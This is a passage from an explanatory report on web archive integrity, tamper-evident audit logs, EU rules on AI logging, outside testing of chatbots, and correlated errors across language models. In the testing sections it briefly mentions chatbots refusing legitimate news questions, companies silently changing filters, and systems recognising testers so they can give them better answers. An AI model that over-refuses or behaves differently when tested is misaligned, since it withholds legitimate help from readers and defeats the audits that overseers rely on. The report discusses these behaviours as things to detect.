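The Archive has been adding sites abroad. Its Canadian branch opened a Vancouver headquarters in 2022 and a full data centre there in 2024, which mirrors content from California. Edwards listed further sites for 2026 in the European Union and the Caribbean. In May 2026 the Internet Archive (2026) announced a Swiss foundation in St. Gallen. It describes the foundation and its American, Canadian and European counterparts as independent libraries.

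A mirror protects against a fire or a raid in California. It protects less against a court order or a dishonest administrator if its software copies deletions as well as additions. The Swiss foundation will count as an independent archive if its staff can refuse an instruction from the San Francisco organization to delete something, and can pay their own bills if that organization closes.

### How libraries check one another's copies

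Stored files can go bad without anyone noticing, because a disc decays or an intruder edits a page. An archivist could keep a master list of hashes and compare each file with it, but then someone has to guard the list for decades. LOCKSS ("Lots Of Copies Keep Stuff Safe"), a system that began at Stanford University, works without a master list. Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2003), in *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting in LOCKSS*, set out how libraries can use it to check their copies of academic journals against one another:

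1. Each library runs a cheap computer that copies the journals it subscribes to from the publisher's website, with the publisher's permission.
2. About every three months, the computer picks 20 other libraries at random from a list of those it has recently dealt with. It asks them to vote on one item, usually a year's issues of a journal.
3. Each voter's computer calculates a hash from its own copy and a fresh random number. Because the number changes every time, a library can't save an old hash and throw the journal away.
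4. The first library compares the 20 hashes with its own copy. If at least 17 match, it keeps the copy. If three or fewer match, it treats its copy as damaged, fetches a replacement from one of the libraries that disagreed, and counts again. Any result from 4 to 16 sets off an alarm, and staff have to investigate.

The alarm works because ordinary decay damages one copy at a time, so normal votes are nearly unanimous. Even in simulations with far more decay than the project saw in practice, the average library had a false alarm about once in 120 years. The publisher doesn't have to worry about libraries giving its text away, because a library sends a replacement only to another library that has shown in an earlier vote that it held the same text.

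This system deliberately limits its own speed. Each library decides when to hold its polls, so an attacker with thousands of machines can't make them happen sooner. Every participant also has to do a demanding calculation, so running many fake libraries takes a lot of computing power.

### What an attacker would have to do

To replace a text without setting off an alarm, an attacker needs a poll in which at most three of the 20 voters are honest. If the attacker secretly controls a third of 1,000 libraries and voters are drawn at random, the chance of such a poll is about 3 in a million. The 667 honest libraries together hold about 2,700 polls a year, so the attacker would wait about 130 years for one.

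The attacker would do better to fill the honest libraries' contact lists first. Voters can nominate other libraries for the lists, and the attacker's libraries would nominate only one another. If they made up half of every list, the attacker's chance per poll would rise to about 1 in 780, which works out to three or four polls a year. To slow this down, the software drops voters it has just relied on from each list and adds names that the library's staff have chosen.

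Maniatis and colleagues simulated an attacker with unlimited computing power who behaved honestly for up to 20 years and then attacked for up to ten. They counted damage as permanent when more than half of all copies were bad. When each poll replaced up to 10% of the list with names chosen by staff, an attacker who initially controlled up to 34% of the libraries never caused permanent damage. Attackers who started with 35% to 40% caused it in at most 12% of runs. With only 4% of names chosen by staff, permanent damage became possible when the attacker started with about 23% of the libraries.

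These are the designers' own simulations, and they make some generous assumptions, such as that libraries run several independently written versions of the software. If they all ran the same program, one flaw could give an attacker control of every library. LOCKSS's *Preservation Principles* gives the same warning about hardware, staff or an organisation that controls every copy. The system also can't help people who read the journal at a library the attacker already controls.

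An attacker could instead try to keep the libraries too busy to finish their polls, so that ordinary decay goes unrepaired. In the simulations, this attack took about 60 machines and set off an alarm after nine months.

Voting shows whether the libraries' copies agree, but not whether the publisher's page was accurate or complete. The method also suits journal articles better than news. A news page that shows different advertisements at each visit gives every library a different hash, so the software has to remove the advertisements before the libraries can usefully compare their copies.

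### Paying for it

David Rosenthal, one of the designers of LOCKSS, argues in *Internet Archive's Storage* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) that long-term preservation is more an economic problem than a technical one. The Internet Archive keeps at least two copies of its data. Rosenthal expects it to lose some anyway but doesn't think this matters much, because a missing page is far more likely never to have been copied than to have been lost by the Archive.

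Pew's figures support spending money on collecting more ordinary pages rather than on making more copies of each. Suppose an archive can afford to store six million copies. It could keep one million pages in six copies each, or three million pages in two. With six copies, it leaves out two million pages, and about 760,000 of those will be gone from their addresses in ten years. With two copies, it will lose about 74,000 of its three million pages over the same period, assuming that copies fail independently at 5% a year and that staff replace them every year. More copies under separate owners are worth the cost for the few records that someone powerful wants to destroy.

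An archive also has bills to pay after it stops collecting. The Internet Archive's data grows by about 20% a year. If the price of storage falls as fast, the yearly cost of storage stays about the same. If the price stops falling, the cost doubles in under four years. Edwards lists the price and availability of components among the Archive's current difficulties. Donors tend to give when a rescue is in the news, but the archive has to pay to keep the copies long afterwards.

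### Finding what the archive holds

Finding an old page in the Wayback Machine usually requires its address, so a resident who has never heard of the bridge story is unlikely to find it there. In *Searching and Exploring the Archived Web with SolrWayback*, Johnston (2026) points out that archives built WARC files for preservation rather than research, and teaches historians to load them into a free program that can search the text. This works for a sample on one computer, but indexing a trillion pages would cost far more.

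Software has more trouble than people getting pages from web archives. In September 2026 Mark Graham, who directs the Wayback Machine, said that waves of automated requests had forced his team to add protections that sometimes shut out real readers. According to Sakis (2026), in *Wayback Machine 429*, people who share an internet address, such as on a company network, are the most likely to see the archive's error page. Common Crawl also limits requests, and some searches of its index take 20 minutes or more, according to Crawlback. A chatbot has to answer in seconds, so its retrieval software will use the live page instead, even if someone rewrote that page last week.

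An archive could keep a fast site for readers and a separate index of addresses, dates and titles for software. Retrieval software could then at least show the user that an older version of a page exists. Some publishers that already block archives for fear of AI companies would object if the archive gave software more than this index.

### Privacy, authors' wishes and archivists' choices

The inspection file names the engineer who gave the warning, and it may also name a junior inspector who missed the cracks and has since changed careers. European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, except where the data is archived in the public interest and erasing it would seriously damage the archive's purpose.

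Courts have tried to settle such conflicts without destroying the record. In 2014 the EU's highest court ruled that a Spanish man could have Google drop old newspaper notices about his debts from searches for his name, while the notices stayed online. The European Court of Human Rights went further in 2023, accepting an order that the Belgian newspaper *Le Soir* remove a driver's name from the online version of a 1994 article about a fatal crash. The judges counted it in the order's favour that the printed edition still had the name, so their reasoning depends on somebody keeping the unaltered original.

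LOCKSS makes such orders harder to carry out. If one library deletes the inspector's name from its copy, it will lose its next poll, and the software will restore the name from another library's copy. The change will last only if the libraries make it together, and a censor would want the same cooperation from them. Keeping copies in several countries has the same effect, because a court in one country can't order a deletion in another. An archive can often meet a fair complaint without altering the stored file, by closing the document to the public for a fixed number of years or removing names from its search index.

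Authors may also want their work forgotten. A woman who deletes the blog she wrote at fifteen has a much better claim than a county that deletes a press release, since officials wrote the press release on the public's behalf. An archive that handles both requests the same way will treat one of them badly. It should also keep a public record of removals. Volunteers already keep such a record for the Wayback Machine, in Archiveteam's *List of websites excluded from the Wayback Machine* (2026).

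Archivists also leave gaps. In 2004 Mike Thelwall and Liwen Vaughan found large differences between countries in how much of their web the Internet Archive had saved. The differences were unintentional and probably came from the sites' ages and how many links led to them. Even planned crawls miss material. Graham said of the 2024 crawl of US government websites, in an interview in the Internet Archive's *Category Archives*, that "we always wind up missing material that should have been included".

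A large crawler can easily miss a small newspaper that few sites link to. A county librarian who copies that newspaper every week will miss things too, but probably not the same things.

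## What audit logs can prove about archives and AI systems

A tamper-evident log can help an archive show that a copy existed by a certain date and has not changed since. Its keeper only adds entries, and outsiders can detect later changes. Suppose a local newspaper denies that its bridge story ever mentioned an engineer, and the county librarian produces a January copy that does. The newspaper could claim that she typed it last week. If several libraries held the story, they could compare copies, but hers may be the only one. If she had logged it in January, she could show that the claim is false.

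### From one hash to a chain

SHA-256, a widely used hashing method, gives a file of any size a 32-byte code called a hash, and nobody has published a practical way to make two files with the same hash. If the librarian had printed the hash of her copy in a national newspaper that January, anyone could now hash the copy and check the result against the printed hash.

An archivist can't buy a printed notice for every page, but she can chain the pages together in a log. Her software computes each new entry from the new page's hash and the previous entry, so the latest entry depends on every page so far. Printing that entry once a week covers the whole collection. If she swapped a January page in June, recomputing the log would change all the later entries, and they would no longer match the printed codes.

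Chains are slow to check, though. To connect an old page to the latest code, a reader needs the hash of every page added since. In a chain of a billion pages, that averages half a billion hashes, or 16 gigabytes.

### A tree with four entries

A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter by combining hashes in pairs. Suppose an archive copies four pages in January.

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Top (the root) | ABCD, computed from AB and CD |
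| Middle | AB, computed from A and B; CD, computed from C and D |
| Bottom | A (council minutes), B (road notice), C (bridge story), D (sports report) |

The archive publishes only the root, ABCD. When a reader asks for proof that the bridge story is in the log, the archive sends the story and two hashes, D and AB. The reader hashes the story to get C, combines C with D to get CD, and combines AB with CD. If the result matches the published root, the story was in the log. If the archive had changed one word, the reader would get a different C and therefore a different root.

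A similar proof shows that the archive has only added to the log. Suppose it adds three pages in February, and their combined hash is EFG. The new root is the hash of the January root, ABCD, combined with EFG. The archive sends EFG to a reader who kept ABCD, and the reader hashes the two together. If the result matches the new root, the four January pages are still in the log, unchanged and in the same order.

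This example comes from *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the standard by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, with simpler labels. The standard also adds one marker before hashing a page and a different one before hashing a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as a page. Proofs get a little longer when no single hash in the new tree covers exactly the pages in the old tree. For example, proving growth from three pages to seven takes four hashes.

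Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof that a page is in it.

| Entries | Hashes needed | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 64 bytes |
| 1,000 | 10 | 320 bytes |
| 1 billion | 30 | 960 bytes |
| 1 trillion | 40 | 1,280 bytes |

Proving that a billion-entry log contains a given entry takes 30 hashes, because 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. Proving that the log has only grown takes at most one more. Even for the Internet Archive's trillion pages, either proof would take about 1.3 kilobytes.

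### How web browsers use these logs

The largest working example is Certificate Transparency. A certificate is a file that lets a browser confirm that it has reached the real website and not an impostor. Companies called certificate authorities issue these files, and a browser normally accepts a certificate for any site from any authority it trusts. In 2011 attackers compromised the Dutch authority DigiNotar, which led to false certificates, and Google engineers began designing public logs in response. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023) describes how the system works in practice:

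1. The authority sends a draft certificate to two or three logs, depending on how long the certificate will last.
2. Each log returns a signed promise to add it, normally within 24 hours.
3. The authority puts the promises into the finished certificate. Chrome rejects certificates that lack them.
4. Monitors read the logs. Anyone can run one, according to the project's website, Certificate Transparency, and a site's owner can subscribe to alerts about new certificates in its name.

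A site's owner can use the logs to discover a false certificate, though the logs don't stop an authority from issuing one. The logs have exposed many ordinary mistakes and some serious misconduct, and in several cases browsers stopped trusting the authority responsible.

However, Merkle proofs alone don't stop a dishonest log operator from keeping two trees and showing the site's owner the one without the false certificate. Each tree would pass every check on its own. In an early draft of the standard, Laurie wrote that people could detect this efficiently by comparing roots. But the later version says that users must treat each log as a trusted third party, because methods for catching a log with two trees were still under development.

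The designers hoped that browsers would exchange roots with one another, which they called gossip. Browsers have no easy way to find one another, and Educated Guesswork reported in 2023 no known case of them doing it. Instead, people who run monitors can compare what they see, and Chrome checks a small sample of certificates against Google's records, which depends on Google being honest.

A newer design, in a draft from the IETF, the body that writes many internet standards, relies on outside witnesses. They check a log, sign its root (a hash that summarizes its current state) and may keep full copies. Each witness could store the last root it signed and refuse to sign a new one without proof that entries had only been added, not changed or removed.

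Suppose an archive has five witnesses, and readers accept a root only if four have signed it. To get two conflicting roots accepted, the archive would need eight signatures from five witnesses, so at least three would have to sign both, which an honest witness would never do. If readers accepted three signatures, a single dishonest witness could be enough. But requiring four means the archive can't publish a new root when two witnesses are offline. The witnesses also have to be independent, so five branches of the same library count as one.

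Browsers accept a log's promise in place of a proof because a new website can't wait hours for the next tree. An archive could avoid this weakness by publishing one root a day and giving readers proofs the next morning. It would still need careful staff. In August 2023 the certificate company DigiCert had to retire a log because a single bit had flipped in one entry, and that November an outage kept thousands of certificates out of a Cloudflare log past the deadline.

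### An archive that changed its own pages

In February 2026, Wikipedia's editors had to decide what to do about archive.today, a service that saves web pages on request and had altered its own copies. Nobody outside the archive knows for certain who runs it. In January, it had begun using its visitors' browsers to flood a small blog with traffic. The blog's owner, Jani Patokallio, had looked into who owns the archive. Mitchsavl (2026) describes these events in *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*, an article in the Signpost, a newspaper that Wikipedia's editors write.

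On 18 February Wikipedia editors found evidence that Archive.today's operator had also changed some saved pages, putting Patokallio's name in place of an alias the operator had used. One was a post on somebody else's blog, and the change made it look as if Patokallio had written comments there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Wikipedia officially blacklists all links to Archive.today*. Two days later the editors agreed to stop using the archive and remove the almost 700,000 links to it.

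The main objection was that many of the saved pages exist nowhere else. One editor also argued that a single case in unusual circumstances didn't show that the operator would alter pages in general. A few days earlier, Mitchsavl had replied to a different editor by asking how anyone could trust the operator not to alter large parts of the archive with an automated tool.

If archive.today had published a daily log root signed by outside parties, editors could have settled much of this argument by checking each saved page, dropping any that failed and keeping the rest. Without a log, they could judge only the operator's character, and on that evidence they were right to stop using the site. They caught the changes only because someone happened to look closely. Other people could see the evidence because an editor had posted archived copies of the altered pages in the discussion.

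A log of stored files would not catch every alteration. *The Power to Never Be Wrong* (Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues, 2025) tested eight web archives using websites built for the purpose. At seven of them, a site's owner could plant code in a page that changed what readers saw long after the archive had saved it. The archived file stays the same, so its hash would still match the log. Archive.today was the exception, because it removes working code and keeps only the page's appearance. It resisted tampering by outsiders better than the other archives, but this did not protect its pages from tampering by its own operator.

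Site owners could also recognise an archive's crawler and send it a different page from the one readers got. The researchers warned all eight archives in April 2025. Perma.cc, which Harvard's Library Innovation Lab runs, had fixed some of the flaws by the time the paper appeared. An archive can limit the damage by making a screenshot and a plain-text version when it saves a page, and logging their hashes too. A second archive with a different crawler can help expose a false page.

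### Truth and omission

A log can show that a file existed by the day the witnesses signed the root. If the librarian logged a copy in January, she can't have typed it in June, though a page she logged in June might be years old. The log can't show that the file is true. If the county issues a press release blaming the cracks on the weather, the release gets the same proof as the inspection file.

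An audit log can't show that the archive left nothing out. If a librarian fails to copy a page on the day she should have, the log's proofs will all still verify. Certificate authorities have a strong reason to log every certificate, because Chrome rejects unlogged ones, but people will read a web page whether or not it has been logged.

An archive can make gaps easier to see by logging its plans in advance. If it logs a plan to copy a newspaper every Monday, a missing copy is obvious. It can also log each removal with a reason. The page disappears, but its hash stays in the tree, so readers can see that something was there.

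### What an AI company would have to log

An archive can't copy a chatbot's answers in advance, but the company can log the settings that shape them. With the county's chatbot for residents, five kinds of log entry would be useful.

| Entry | What the company would record | What a resident or auditor could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A new identifier and hash for every update | Whether the model changed between two answers |
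| System prompt | The full text, logged before it takes effect | That the chatbot had to follow the county's press releases |
| Documents retrieved | Address, time and hash of each page | Whether the software ever fetched the newspaper's story |
| Filters applied | Which rules blocked or changed a draft answer | Whether a filter removed the engineer's warning |
| Policy changes | New rules on sources or topics, with dates and reasons | When the county's own site began to get preference |

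The hash of a retrieved document connects the AI company's log to an archive's log. If a newspaper later rewrites its story, a reader can look up the hash in the archive's log and find out which version the chatbot used.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, lists the usual contents of current AI logs as inputs, outputs, times, calls to other software, model versions and errors. It argues that such logs miss many failures in how people and AI systems work together, such as confusion over who should check an answer. System prompts, filters and policy changes aren't on the list either, although they are the easiest ways for an owner to steer a chatbot.

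Policy changes can mislead researchers as well as readers. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes an online platform that temporarily changed its algorithm while researchers were studying it and didn't disclose the change. Readers of their results would have mistaken the temporary algorithm for the normal one.

Some rules have to stay secret. A published list of blocked spam sites, for example, would help spammers. The company could log the hash of such a rule and show the text only to an auditor. It could not then rewrite the rule after a scandal and claim the new wording had been there all along.

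But a company could log one prompt and run another. Some server chips can make this harder by signing a statement of what software they are running, and an auditor can inspect the system in person. Neither check is as strong as the proof that a page is in a tree.

### What companies publish and what EU law requires

Some companies publish their system prompts. Anthropic began posting dated versions of the prompts for its Claude apps in 2024. xAI put Grok's prompts on GitHub after an unauthorised change in May 2025. GitHub's version history is a chain of hashes, but if the owner replaced the whole chain, only people with an earlier copy would know.

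European law goes further in some respects, but its rules on logs don't cover ordinary chatbots.

| Rule | Who it covers | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | High-risk AI systems | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Chatbots, among others | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
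| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Very large platforms and search engines | Explaining algorithms to regulators and giving approved researchers data | January 2027 for ChatGPT |

The EU AI Act's Article 12 requires logs that help identify risks and monitor a system after its release. The logs don't have to be tamper-evident or public. The article specifies what logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Logs from those systems must name the database searched, which is close to what a reader would want to know about retrieval.

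The rules for high-risk systems cover uses such as hiring, policing and credit, so they normally don't apply to a chatbot that answers questions about the news. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that July, mainly because the technical standards weren't ready, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. High-risk systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

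On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the first AI chatbot to be designated this way (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI must now assess the risks its service poses, including to media pluralism, and undergo independent audits. Regulators can ask it to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). The Commission can also order a company to give it access (Freshfields, *Algorithmic transparency under the DSA*).

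It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the DSA designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation rests on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. ChatGPT also answers many questions without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a related system whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the Commission hasn't settled this.

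Access for researchers may turn out to be the most useful part. AlgorithmWatch is already using it to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking clicks from news sites. But researchers can only study records that exist. If one asks in 2028 which system prompt ChatGPT used in March 2027, whether they get an answer will depend largely on what OpenAI decided to keep.

### Logging the system and not the reader

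The simplest log would record every question and answer, which would endanger the people asking. Someone who asks a chatbot whether an engineer can lose her job for talking to a reporter has probably revealed a good deal about herself. Leaving out the questions doesn't remove the danger. If a public log shows that the software fetched a county inspection file at 3:14 on Tuesday afternoon, and nobody else had asked about that file all year, the county can tell that someone is looking into it.

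Certificate Transparency has the same problem. When a browser requests proof about one certificate from a log, the log's operator learns which site the user is visiting. By default, Chrome instead asks Google about a group of certificates at once, so Google can't tell which one the browser received.

An AI company could publish a log that contains no data about individual users. The log could record model versions, system prompts, filter rules and policy changes, all of which describe the system. If the company tests two prompts on different groups of users, it can log both prompts and the share of users who get each.

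The company could send the person who asked a signed receipt for each answer. The receipt would list the log entries in force at that moment, the pages the software fetched and any filter that changed the answer. It should include its proofs, so that the reader doesn't have to request them from the log. The company could then delete its own copy. A reader with a complaint could show the receipt to a journalist or an auditor.

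Publishing hashes of people's questions could expose the questions, because anyone could hash a list of likely questions and look for matches. Adding a long random number to each question before hashing it prevents this, as long as only the person who asked keeps the number.

Companies could also publish monthly totals of how often their software used each website. To protect readers, they would have to leave out very small numbers, which would usually exclude a local newspaper's story about a bridge. Yearly totals would help a little.

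EU law leaves the same conflict open. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but data protection law takes precedence. It makes more sense to set different retention periods for different records. A company can delete people's questions within weeks and keep the history of its prompts and filters permanently.

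### Testing answers from outside

Researchers can publish their own test questions in full because these don't reveal what any private reader asked. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest such tests. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages, and professional journalists judged the answers.

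An EBU press release (2025) reports that 45% of answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing was seriously wrong in 31%, and 20% contained major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

The answers had improved since an earlier BBC study, although the EBU and BBC warn in the full report that results from many broadcasters can't be compared directly with results from one. The figures are also old, because all four companies have since changed their models. The broadcasters don't seem to have repeated the test in 2026, so this work doesn't show whether the problems have shrunk.

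A companion toolkit from the EBU and BBC lists the failures that testers should look for, including refusals to answer legitimate news questions, invented links, and answers that change too much with the wording of the question. Another is crediting the wrong outlet for a story that several outlets republished, which can make one report look like several.

Repeated tests can also expose silent changes, where a company replaces a model or edits a filter without telling anyone. Every month, testers would ask identically worded questions about the county government and about ordinary subjects such as cooking, and record the refusals, the websites cited and the claims in the answers. If refusals rise on both kinds of question, the model has probably become more cautious in general. If they rise only on questions about the county government, the cause is probably narrower.

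Companies could train their models to do well on a fixed set of questions, so testers could keep some questions secret and publish only a hash of the list. When the testers reveal the questions a year later, anyone can compare the list with the hash to check that the testers didn't choose the questions afterwards to make a company look bad.

### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a chatbot refuses 5% of questions about local government in March, and testers want to notice if the rate reaches 10% by June. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of catching a real rise. Let p₁ be 0.05, p₂ be 0.10 and p be their average, 0.075. The number of questions needed at each date is

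n = [1.96 √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detecting the rise. The two terms in the square brackets are 0.730 and 0.312, which add up to 1.042. Squaring that and dividing by 0.05² gives 434.3, so the testers need 435 questions at each date. On average they would see about 22 refusals in March and 44 in June. Detecting a smaller rise, from 5% to 7%, would take about 2,200 questions at each date.

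The formula assumes 435 separate questions. If the testers ask 87 questions five times each, and the correlation between repeated answers is 0.5, their 435 answers are equivalent to only 145 independent ones under the formula for overlapping sources. If they use the same questions in March and June, fewer than 435 may be enough, because they can compare each question's answers across the two months.

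Testers who track many measures at once also need a stricter limit on false alarms for each one. With 20 unrelated measures and a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, every run of the test has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Cutting the risk on each measure to 0.25% keeps the total at about 5%, but raises the number of questions needed from 435 to about 830.

A test can show that an AI system's answers changed without showing why. The company may have updated the model, edited the prompt, added a filter or changed its search index, and a log should record which. If answers about a county shift in the first week of April and the log lists a new system prompt on 2 April, auditors can start with that prompt. If the log has no entry for that week, either something outside the company's control changed, such as the web pages themselves, or the company left a change out of its log.

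A company might also recognise the testers and give them better answers than other users get, just as a website can send a false page to an archive's crawler. Volunteers who ask from their own accounts are harder to spot. They should ask the researchers' questions and send back only those answers, so that nobody has to hand over a private chat history.

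## What plural AI providers and search indexes would require

Checking logs and repeating tests takes time and expertise. A resident who doubts the county chatbot's answer about the bridge can more quickly ask a second assistant. But the second answer adds evidence only if that assistant could have answered differently. If both assistants run on the same model or search the same index, their answers may come from the same source.

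### What assistants with different names may share

Suppose a reader can choose among ten assistants, which fall into the hypothetical groups in the table below. The formula for the effective number of sources applies here if r is the share of all pairs of assistants that fall in the same group. For example, if five assistants use one web index, four use another and one has its own, 16 of the 45 pairs share an index, so r is about 0.36 and the effective number of sources is about 2.4.

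| What they share | How the ten divide | Worth | What could affect a whole group at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | One pair, eight alone | 8.3 | An order from management |
| Main funder | 4, 2, four alone | 4.2 | The funder pulling out |
| Base model | 4, 3, three alone | 3.6 | A fact the model never learned |
| Web index | 5, 4, 1 | 2.4 | A page missing from the index |
| Country | 7, 2, 1 | 1.9 | A law or court order |
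| Main source of training text | All 10 | 1.0 | A site that blocks the crawler |

How many independent sources the ten amount to therefore depends on the threat. They protect readers well against an owner who edits a system prompt, but poorly against a government that can give orders to seven of them.

The last row is close to how developers work, because many of them start from Common Crawl. Unless they filter it, they may all inherit the scripted Chinese newspaper articles that Waight and colleagues found.

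Readers often can't see these connections. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's text-unicorn with Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer. When both models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

### Three assistants and one question

Suppose three assistants each get 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.8% of questions (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If instead each of the others has a 60% chance of being wrong when one is wrong, all three are wrong on 7.2% (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6).

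| | Independent errors | Linked errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 51.2% | 68.8% |
| They disagree | 48.0% | 24.0% |
| All three wrong | 0.8% | 7.2% |
| Chance that a unanimous answer is wrong | 1.5% | 9.5% |

A reader who relies on one assistant gets a wrong answer 20% of the time. When three assistants give the same answer, the chance that it is wrong falls to 1.5% if their errors are independent, but only to 9.5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, the assistants also disagree half as often as independent ones would, so the reader has fewer prompts to check an answer. Three such assistants are worth 1.5 independent ones.

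### How often real models make the same mistakes

Kim and colleagues analyzed results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. On one, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On the other, which covered 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or built on the same base architecture matched more often. So did accurate models, even when they came from different companies and used different architectures. People who choose several assistants for their accuracy will therefore tend to get ones that make the same mistakes.

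Using models from different providers reduces the correlation between their errors only slightly. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine providers on a mix of questions and found an average error correlation of 0.53 within a provider and 0.46 between providers. At those rates, ten assistants from one company would be equivalent to 1.7 independent assistants, and ten from different companies to 1.9.

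Three other tests give similar results. Kohli had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured forecasting errors within and across four model families. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events on the forecasting site Metaculus in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026).

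| Source | Models | Average error correlation | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 15 from nine providers | 0.46 | 2.0 |
| Kohli | 9 from seven companies | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Preference Optimization* | 10 copies of one model | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| *Preference Optimization* | 10 with different models | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Spiro | 3 from three companies | 0.77 | 1.2 |

Spiro's figure is probably too high for this purpose. Spiro defines error as the gap between the forecast and what happened, so a surprising event pushes every forecaster's error the same way, even when the forecasters share nothing. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but these come from another study that may have measured errors differently. The three models are also old.

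Averages across pairs of models can make the whole set look safer than it is. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems, and all of them failed the same 17, or 5.2%. The rate predicted from the correlations between pairs was 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, and some of these apparent failures could be mistakes in the answer key. But if the result holds, there are questions that every model gets wrong, and adding more models won't help with those.

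Taking a vote among models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but correct models were usually outvoted when the others shared a misconception. Kohli's nine judges were right on only 91% of the items where they all agreed.

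Choosing models for their differences helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models chosen to differ from one another with other groups of equal ability. When each group voted, the diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten tests, an average of 1.3 fewer per 100 questions. On the hardest test, they did this partly by leaving more questions unanswered, which is what readers should want when models disagree.

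None of these tests involved finding a local newspaper's story on the web, a task for which the choice of index probably matters more than the choice of model.

### Oak, hammer, serendipity

Most questions people ask a chatbot have no single correct answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 70 models to 100 open-ended requests. The average similarity between different models' answers was 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. In the best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and nearly all of them seemed to describe time as either a river or a weaver.

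Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object that any two answers to the same request will look alike to this kind of software, in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). They picked out pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the metaphor test with newer models and found one dominant answer, the river, in 80.5% of responses, followed by many rare ones. Rewording the request made the answers more varied. Nobody in this dispute has yet collected human answers to the same requests.

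To avoid relying on similarity scores, Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, put 96 requests for a single word, such as "Name a tree," to 105 models, normally eight times each. The models answered "oak" 95% of the time when asked for a tree and "hammer" 95% of the time when asked for a tool. Asked for any word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 18 of the 20 categories where Parikh had comparable human data, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's.

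Training on the same web only partly explains why the models so often give the same answers. If models picked among these answers in proportion to how common the words are, the top answer's share would average about 12%, but it was 63%. Parikh looked for the cause in three families of models whose developers had published copies from several stages of training. The largest shift toward the common answers came when the developers trained the models on example replies. This suggests that companies that wanted their models to differ could do a good deal about it without finding a different body of text to train on.

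It does no harm if every chatbot names the oak, but agreement about what to keep in a summary matters more. According to *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), models agree with each other several times more than with readers about which sentences of a text are important. Readers also disagree among themselves, so ten people reading the inspection file would probably notice different things, while ten chatbots summarising it might all drop the same sentence.

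On some political questions, though, companies' models differ widely. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put Swiss ballot questions to eight models in German. Grok answered yes to 6% of them and Llama to 65%. Mistral's model answered yes to 17% in German and 82% in Romansh, although it refused many of the Romansh questions. A reader who sees such differences learns that the answer depends on the model, but a second opinion is of little use if it changes with the language of the question.

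### Two reporters and one assistant

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a group can do worse when everyone uses the same good system than when each member relies on their own weaker judgement. In their model, two firms, in random order, each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate one that a vendor sells to both.

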